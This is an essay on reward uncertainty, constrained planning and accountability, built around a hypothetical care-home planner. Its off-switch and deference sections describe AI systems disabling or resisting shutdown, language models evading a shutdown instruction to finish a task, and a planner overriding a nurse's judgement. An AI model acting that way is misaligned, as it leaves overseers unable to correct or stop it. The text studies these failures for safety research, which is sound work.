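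Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, extend rectangularity beyond maximin. They derive an equation that links an agent's judgement of a whole plan to its step-by-step judgements. With a single probability distribution, the equation reduces to the ordinary rule that today's expectation is the average of tomorrow's expectations. They also require the agent to prefer any plan that gives more discounted utility in every state, and to rank future plans the same way regardless of what has already happened or when the plans start. Under these conditions, the agent's aversion to ambiguity cannot depend on how well off people are. A developer who accepts them all could not make the planner more cautious for frail residents merely because those residents score lower under every plan.

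### Haviv's example

Constraints also have this problem outside lotteries. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that the best policy under constraints can violate Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached.

In his example, an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. With probability 1/2, it enters a region where it gets no reward and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a junction and chooses between two other regions.

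| Choice at the junction | Reward per step | Bad states in that region | Average seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer region | $10 | 5% | 12.5% |
| Richer region | $20 | 10% | 15% |

An agent that plans from the start must choose the safer region, but an agent that begins at the junction can choose the richer one, since 10% is within the limit. The two agents should act differently even though they face the same future and have the same rule.

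Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) show in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* that the original plan is still optimal at the junction if the limit there is 5%. In their terms, the agent has "spent" the other 7.5 percentage points on the way. They accept that some people will find this unsatisfying because the limit now depends on what happened earlier.

Dependence on the past is reasonable when the agent has used up part of a budget, like the fuel in McMahan and Zhu's car. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an action that uses none of the budget and one that uses some lead to the same state, but a risky action is then acceptable only after the first. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) makes a similar point that limits on the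 probability of exceeding a budget are consistent over time only if the agent tracks how much it has used.

At Haviv's junction, though, the agent has not used up any of its limit. The limit is tighter because the agent might have entered a bad region, even though it did not. The care-home lottery is similar. A is acceptable under the floor only because B might have come up, but that possibility does little to help the resident who gets A.

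Chong and colleagues show that changing the limit can also make it far too loose. In their example, a person wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time on average, and has a small chance of winning the lottery. Someone who doesn't win and lives carefully is broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, their formula gives winners a limit of 1,020%, so a winner can squander everything. Winning is too rare for this to push the average above 30%. For the same reason, a minimum for average comfort across a care home could leave a resident with a rare condition unprotected.

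### Limits that stay consistent

Replanning at every step with the original limit can be worse than either approach. *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) gives the example of a traveller who wants to minimise average journey time while keeping its variance below 360 squared minutes. The best plan starts with a detour to a place where the traveller learns how busy the roads are, then uses one route if traffic is normal and another if it is busy. If the traveller replans there, the second route breaks the limit on variance, so the traveller takes the first route in both cases. The journey is then always five minutes longer than it would have been without the detour.

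Several methods instead carry an adjusted limit forward. In Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, the agent chooses each action together with limits for all the states that might follow, so that meeting the later limits guarantees the original one. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a fixed formula for the new budget:

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

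Here $\delta$ is the old budget, $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the new state, and $Q_C^*(s,a)$ is the lowest expected cost after the action just taken. Every next state gets the same allowance above its own minimum. Without discounting, this would give lottery winners a limit about 10 percentage points above their lowest achievable rate, which removes most of the licence to squander. It would still set a 5% limit at Haviv's junction, because the original plan left no allowance above the minimum.

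Haviv's remedy is to require the limit to hold in every possible run, not just on average. Osogami and Morimura prove a related result. With a suitable objective, such as an ordinary expected value, the best plan stays best as long as every policy that meets the constraints now will still meet them later. A limit on the worst possible total has this property. In the care home, requiring at least 4 in every run leads to plan C, and the planner has no reason to reconsider.

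But a limit on every run can be impossible to meet. In Haviv's example, half the runs enter a region where the agent spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever it does. Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to the parts of the problem that the agent's decisions affect. An agent at the junction could then choose the richer region wherever it started. Someone has to decide which harms the agent can affect, and a developer could misuse that decision by classifying preventable sores as bad luck.

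### The off-switch game

Some researchers hope that uncertainty about rewards will make an agent accept correction without a separate rule. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain how good a proposed action would be for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

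If she allows the action exactly when its value $U$ to her is not negative, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. Its advantage over the better of them is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

The first term is what the robot gains compared with switching itself off, and the second is the harm it avoids compared with acting at once. The advantage is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot must also treat her decision as informative, because it would have no such reason to wait if it regarded the off switch as a random event.

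Neth illustrates this with an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. If the value of the booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. The assistant gains less by asking when it is surer that the booking is good for the user.

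If people make mistakes, this small advantage can disappear. Suppose the care-home planner gives reported comfort a probability $q$ of at least 1/2, and a nurse picks the wrong plan with probability $e$. Using A at once is worth $10q$, and obeying the nurse is worth $8 + 2q - 8e$. Obeying is better exactly when $1 - q$ is greater than $e$, which means the planner is more likely to be wrong than the nurse is. At $q = 0.95$, the planner will not obey a nurse who is wrong a tenth of the time. It may still listen to her, but as Neth notes, an agent can value information without deferring to the person who provides it.

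Other complications weaken the case for waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI can have new reasons to disable its off switch when it and the person each see only part of the situation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that people who must choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently each time. A robot that assumes people can rank everything will mistake this for error and become less willing to defer. The paper recommends letting people say that two options are incomparable.

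Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem just by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### When the agent has learned all it can

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this approach between two AI safety organisations. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) favours it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that it will not keep an advanced AI under control.

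The objection is that deferring is only one way to learn what people want. An agent could watch people until it has learned all it can and then act on its own conclusions. It would then have no further reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, but they acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

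The developer can't avoid this by making the agent believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, because the agent defers to people only if it thinks their choices are informative.

One reply is that an agent that has learned the right reward no longer needs correcting, and obeying a mistaken person can do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. This reply is good if the agent's learning can be trusted, but an off switch is most useful when the learning has gone wrong, for instance because the true reward was never among the candidates. An agent that is uncertain about its goal therefore still needs a good candidate set and a sound way of learning from people.

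Even unlimited data can leave several rewards in the set. An agent with exact probabilities would then maximise the average of the remaining rewards, as if it were certain that the average was the goal. A maximin agent would stay cautious and use its mixture forever. Neither would have any reason to keep deferring or to ask about the remaining ambiguity, because no answer could reduce it.

The alternative is to impose deference as a constraint. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no gain on the task can justify disobeying it. This gives up the continuity axiom, as the care-home floor does. The priority has to be part of how the agent chooses, since a written instruction may not be enough. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models sometimes evaded a shutdown instruction to finish a task. Most of the models resisted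 more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over a user's messages.

Suppose the developer requires the planner to do what the nurse says. At $q = 0.95$, the planner calculates that obeying her is worth 9.1 and using A is worth 9.5, so the rule seems to lose 0.4 points. But if the planner got its 0.95 from notes that never mention sores, and bodily comfort is the right reward, then obeying her is worth 7.2 on average and using A is worth 0.

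## Who is accountable for the contents of the set

Suppose the developer leaves out that rule, the planner overrides the nurse and uses plan A, and the resident develops a severe sore. Who is to blame depends partly on whether the set was meant to represent imprecise beliefs or to impose safety constraints.

If the set was a belief, the developer has to defend it as a conclusion from evidence. The family can ask what data the planner learned from, which reward functions it could consider, and how it decided which ones fit the data. If the set was a constraint, they should ask who had the authority to decide what the planner would protect and how much protection was enough. A software company might have an excellent argument for a floor of 5 without being entitled to choose that number for someone else's mother.

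### What the designer wanted and what the agent received

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who receives only a reward signal. They ask separately what the task is and which signal would convey it to Bob. Alice may know every detail of the situation, while Bob has to learn from interaction and may be unable to represent much of what she knows.

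So Alice can want the wrong thing, or want the right thing but send a signal that fails to express it. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, no reward function that depends only on the current step can express exactly what she wants.

One of their small examples also applies to the care home. Suppose the developer would accept any policy that turns the resident in the morning, the afternoon or both, and wants to rule out only never turning her. If the reward makes all three acceptable policies equally good, turning her makes no difference in the morning or in the afternoon, so never turning her is just as good. The developer can fix this by adding a small reward for each turn, but the planner will then always turn her twice.

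An investigator cannot tell from the reward functions alone whether the developer never cared about sores or cared but failed to convey it, so they also need a record of the task.

### Three ways the set can fail

| What went wrong | Who must answer if the set was a belief | Who must answer if it was a constraint | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward was never in the set | Whoever chose which rewards the planner could consider | Whoever listed what the planner must protect | Rewards considered and rejected, with reasons and dates |
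| The threshold was too low | Whoever chose the rule for acting on the belief | Whoever set the threshold | The reason for the number, who approved it, and residents' actual comfort |
| The evidence was misleading | Whoever selected the evidence and decided how far to trust it | Whoever relaxed a constraint because of it | The original notes, independent skin checks, and a log of changes to the set |

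Suppose the developer's real goal included company, which neither reward measures, and the planner keeps a resident alone in her room for weeks. More data would not have helped, because the planner could not represent the missing reward. Even on the belief reading, this failure results from a choice someone made before any evidence arrived. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, call a model "underfeaturized" when it leaves out features that people may want to argue about. They want developers to discuss such omissions with the people affected. The record matters here because it can show whether the developer failed to think of company or left it out to save money, which are different faults.

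When a threshold seems too low, who is accountable depends first on whether the planner met it. If average bodily comfort was 3 despite a floor of 5, the engineers have to explain why. If the planner met the floor and residents still developed sores, whoever chose 5 has to explain that choice. A planner that applies maximin to its beliefs has no threshold. Its guarantee of 5 follows from the set and the rule, so the family should question whoever chose the rule or, on a two-part account, whoever chose the cautiousness coefficient.

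An earlier paper with the same main title, by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), describes a dispute about a confidence threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, to compare photographs of members of Congress with public arrest photographs. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40% were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the software was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower threshold than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

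A log of the setting would not have ended this argument because, as Dobbe and colleagues explain, Amazon judged the software by its agreements with customers, while the ACLU judged it by the protection it gave the public. A care-home developer who lets each home adjust the floor could end up in the same dispute, so the contract should state who is responsible for the number as well as which number is recommended.

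Suppose nurses wrote their notes to brief the next shift, and nobody told them that a program would use the notes to work out what matters. If the notes mislead the program because they never mention sores, it was the developer who chose to treat them as evidence about the goal, though the nurses may be easier to blame. Even a floor on bodily comfort would not have helped if a manager had lifted it because the notes looked reassuring. A dated log would distinguish the manager's decision from a change the planner made by itself.

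### How much evidence is enough

The table separates evidence from decisions, but someone who drops a candidate reward must judge that the evidence against it is strong enough. Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge how serious a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

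The same reasoning applies to the care-home set. Suppose the developer will drop bodily comfort once doing so gives a better average score than staying cautious. With the original scores, that means dropping it when reported comfort is more than 50% likely to be right.

Now suppose the developer decides that a severe sore is much worse than the table implies, and lowers plan A's bodily score from 0 to −40. The maximin choice is then plan C, which guarantees 4, and dropping bodily comfort is worthwhile only if the probability is above 88%. At 70%, the developer would drop bodily comfort under the original scores and keep it under the new ones, although the evidence about the goal is the same. The resulting set depends partly on how bad the developer thinks sores are, even though it looks like a report of what the planner has learned.

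In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) argues that such judgements enter long before the final decision. Her examples come from animal studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Researchers must choose how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as significant. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a better test, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error. Researchers also risk error when they decide which data are sound and which background assumptions to rely on.

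The care-home developer faces similar choices. Suppose a note reads "uncomfortable when moved". It could mean that the resident dislikes being turned, which counts against plan B, or that she has a sore, which counts in its favour. Whoever codes the note has to pick one reading, and can reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm. Anyone who later sees only the planner's probabilities will not know that the coder made this choice.

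Douglas gives values an indirect role: they help decide how much risk of error to accept, but they are not evidence that a hypothesis is true. On her account, the expense of turning residents gives a developer no reason to believe that bodily comfort was never the goal.

### Can the two judgements be kept apart?

The standard reply is that scientists should report probabilities and leave others to decide what to do. The planner could likewise keep every candidate, assign each a probability, and let a separate rule determine how cautious to be. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of 0.7 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, which again requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

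That answer is weak when applied to an ideal reasoner, who could have a probability without first accepting a claim about it. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, tests the argument on an idealised Bayesian and concludes that it does not show that a perfect scientist must make value judgements.

Rudner's argument is stronger when applied to real advisers and real programs. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* defends his conclusion by considering the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. If a planner's software can only record each candidate reward function as in or out of the set, someone has to decide whether to include a candidate with a probability of 7%.

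An analyst who hedges everything makes fewer mistakes but tells people less. Hicks (2020), in *Comment*, summarises a paper written with P. D. Magnus and Jessey Wright, which argues that trade-offs in scientific inquiry are unavoidable. Defenders of value-free science have pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which states how uncertain its findings are. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to "translate" claims and so does not escape the problem.

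A partial separation still helps with accountability. The developer can write down the probability of 0.7, the score of −40 and the resulting cut-off of 88%. A doctor could then challenge the probability with skin examinations, and residents could challenge the score by explaining how much they would mind a sore. To check the effect of judgements hidden in the data, the developer could recode the ambiguous notes the other way and report whether the set changes. Rudner would probably have approved, since he thought science became more objective when scientists stated their value judgements precisely.

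### When there is no right reward to find

So far the dispute has been about how to learn the right reward. Suppose instead that the resident wants to stay in her chair, her daughter wants the staff to turn her, and the nurses disagree with each other. Better data would give a more exact picture of each person's wishes, but it wouldn't settle whose should prevail.

Dobbe and colleagues use "normative indeterminacy" to mean a lack of agreed standards for what the system should do. They contrast it with normative uncertainty, where the agent is missing facts it could learn. Treating the set of reward functions as a belief assumes normative uncertainty. A defender of the belief reading could say that the planner is unsure what everyone would agree to after talking it over, but this defense works only if they would agree.

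They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of hard choices, in which neither option is better, the two are not equal, and the choice may still matter a great deal. Since no measurement can settle such a choice, they want developers to settle it with the people affected and make public commitments about how the system will work, including who is responsible for limiting the damage after an accident.

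Dobbe and colleagues also give dissent a special role. To a learning program, one angry letter from the daughter after months of praise is an unusual data point that may barely change the probabilities. They would treat the letter as a challenge to the planner's purpose. They want people to be able to leave a system ("exit") or to change it by complaining ("voice"). A frail resident cannot easily move to another home, so voice matters more to her. If people still cannot agree, the developer should be willing not to build the system at all.

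This makes the constraint reading more attractive where people disagree about values, but also more demanding. A floor that the developer chose without consulting the residents has little authority over them. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge the tension between including enough people and reaching a workable decision. Their framework offers questions for managing this tension but no rule for breaking a deadlock, so the home still needs to agree in advance who has the final word.

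### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a learning system causes harm and nobody had enough foresight or control to be fairly blamed. The belief reading makes it easy to claim such a gap. The developer can say that the planner formed its own view, the nurses can say that they only wrote notes, and the home can say that it bought a finished product.

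The claim is often too generous. Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, are morally responsible for the predictable consequences of their errors. If the developer could have foreseen that handover notes would omit sores, "the planner learned it" is a poor excuse. A gap in responsibility remains only where nobody could reasonably have anticipated the mistake, and even then someone chose to deploy a planner that could make mistakes of that kind.

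The constraint reading closes the accountability gap by identifying someone who chose the set, but the blame may then fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. Suppose the developer lets a nurse lift the floor on bodily comfort but gives her ten seconds to decide and no information about the resident's skin. The log should record what she could see and how long she had, as well as the fact that she lifted the floor. Otherwise, it will make her look more responsible than she was.

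Dobbe and colleagues connect the phrase to the question of whether cities should reform themselves to use face recognition safely or engineers should improve the software until cities can trust it. The answer determines whether officials or engineers are responsible for making its use safe. In the care home, the developer could ask nurses to write fuller notes or build a planner that copes with the notes they already write. If the developer asks for fuller notes without giving the nurses more time, they take on the responsibility without the time they need to meet it.

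### Explaining a lottery to the person who lost it

A cautious planner may be hard to defend even if everyone agrees on the set, because its best policy can involve choosing at random. For example, the resident with the sore may have been left in her chair because a random draw selected A.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers, which a computer can regenerate from the same starting value, can make such decisions reproducible. An inspector could then rerun the draw and confirm that nobody had singled out the resident. But the family also wants to know why there was a lottery.

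A developer who relies on the belief reading can say that nobody knew which kind of comfort mattered, and that the lottery kept the planner from giving every resident the wrong plan. The family can answer that the lottery also ensured that some residents would get the wrong plan. With a separate draw for each resident, the planner gives the wrong plan to about three-eighths of them if bodily comfort is what matters, and to about five-eighths if reported comfort is.

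A floor on the average makes the explanation worse, because the developer has to tell the family that other residents' bodily comfort made up for hers.

People accept lotteries for scarce things, such as places in an oversubscribed school, but the care home could give everyone plan C and guarantee 4 on both measures. The developer therefore has to explain why raising the guaranteed average from 4 to 5 was worth leaving some residents with a bodily score of 0. The home could instead use A and B on different days for each resident, so that everyone gets the mixture, but this is acceptable only if a few days in the chair do no lasting harm.

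Avoiding lotteries is harder in larger problems. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that it is NP-hard to check whether any policy without randomness meets the constraints. The proof takes the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start, and turns it into a constrained decision problem. The best policy without randomness can also be far worse than the best policy with it. So a developer may have a good reason to use a lottery, but should be able to show what would have been lost by using the alternatives.

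### What the law makes developers disclose

Recent laws require some AI developers to keep or publish similar records. None of the provisions described here mentions reward sets, so applying them to such sets is an inference from their wording.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), it applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million and train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce catastrophic risks and use outside assessors. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to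 the state within 15 days.

The law lets developers choose their own thresholds. The California State Assembly's analysis described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a detailed description of how the developer handles each subject, and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not let individuals sue over violations or stop a developer from arguing that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so it leaves open who must answer for a failure.

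The care-home planner would almost certainly fall outside both state laws, which define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The thresholds in the published frameworks also concern a model's capabilities, not a minimum level of comfort. But if a large developer relied on a cautious reward set to reduce catastrophic risk, its framework would probably have to describe that safeguard, and weakening it could count as a material change that needs a published justification.

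The EU AI Act comes closer to the planner's design. Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system to document what the system "is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters, and the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions. The provider must also document trade-offs in the technical solutions it adopted to meet the act's requirements. This documentation is for regulators, and the provider does not have to publish it.

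These duties are not yet in force. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The planner might fall into the second group if it counted as a medical device.

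If it did, its developer would probably have to document the candidate rewards, the floor on bodily comfort and the reasons for both. To give those reasons in full, the developer would have to explain whether bodily comfort was in the set because they thought it might be the true goal, or because they had decided to protect it whether or not it was.
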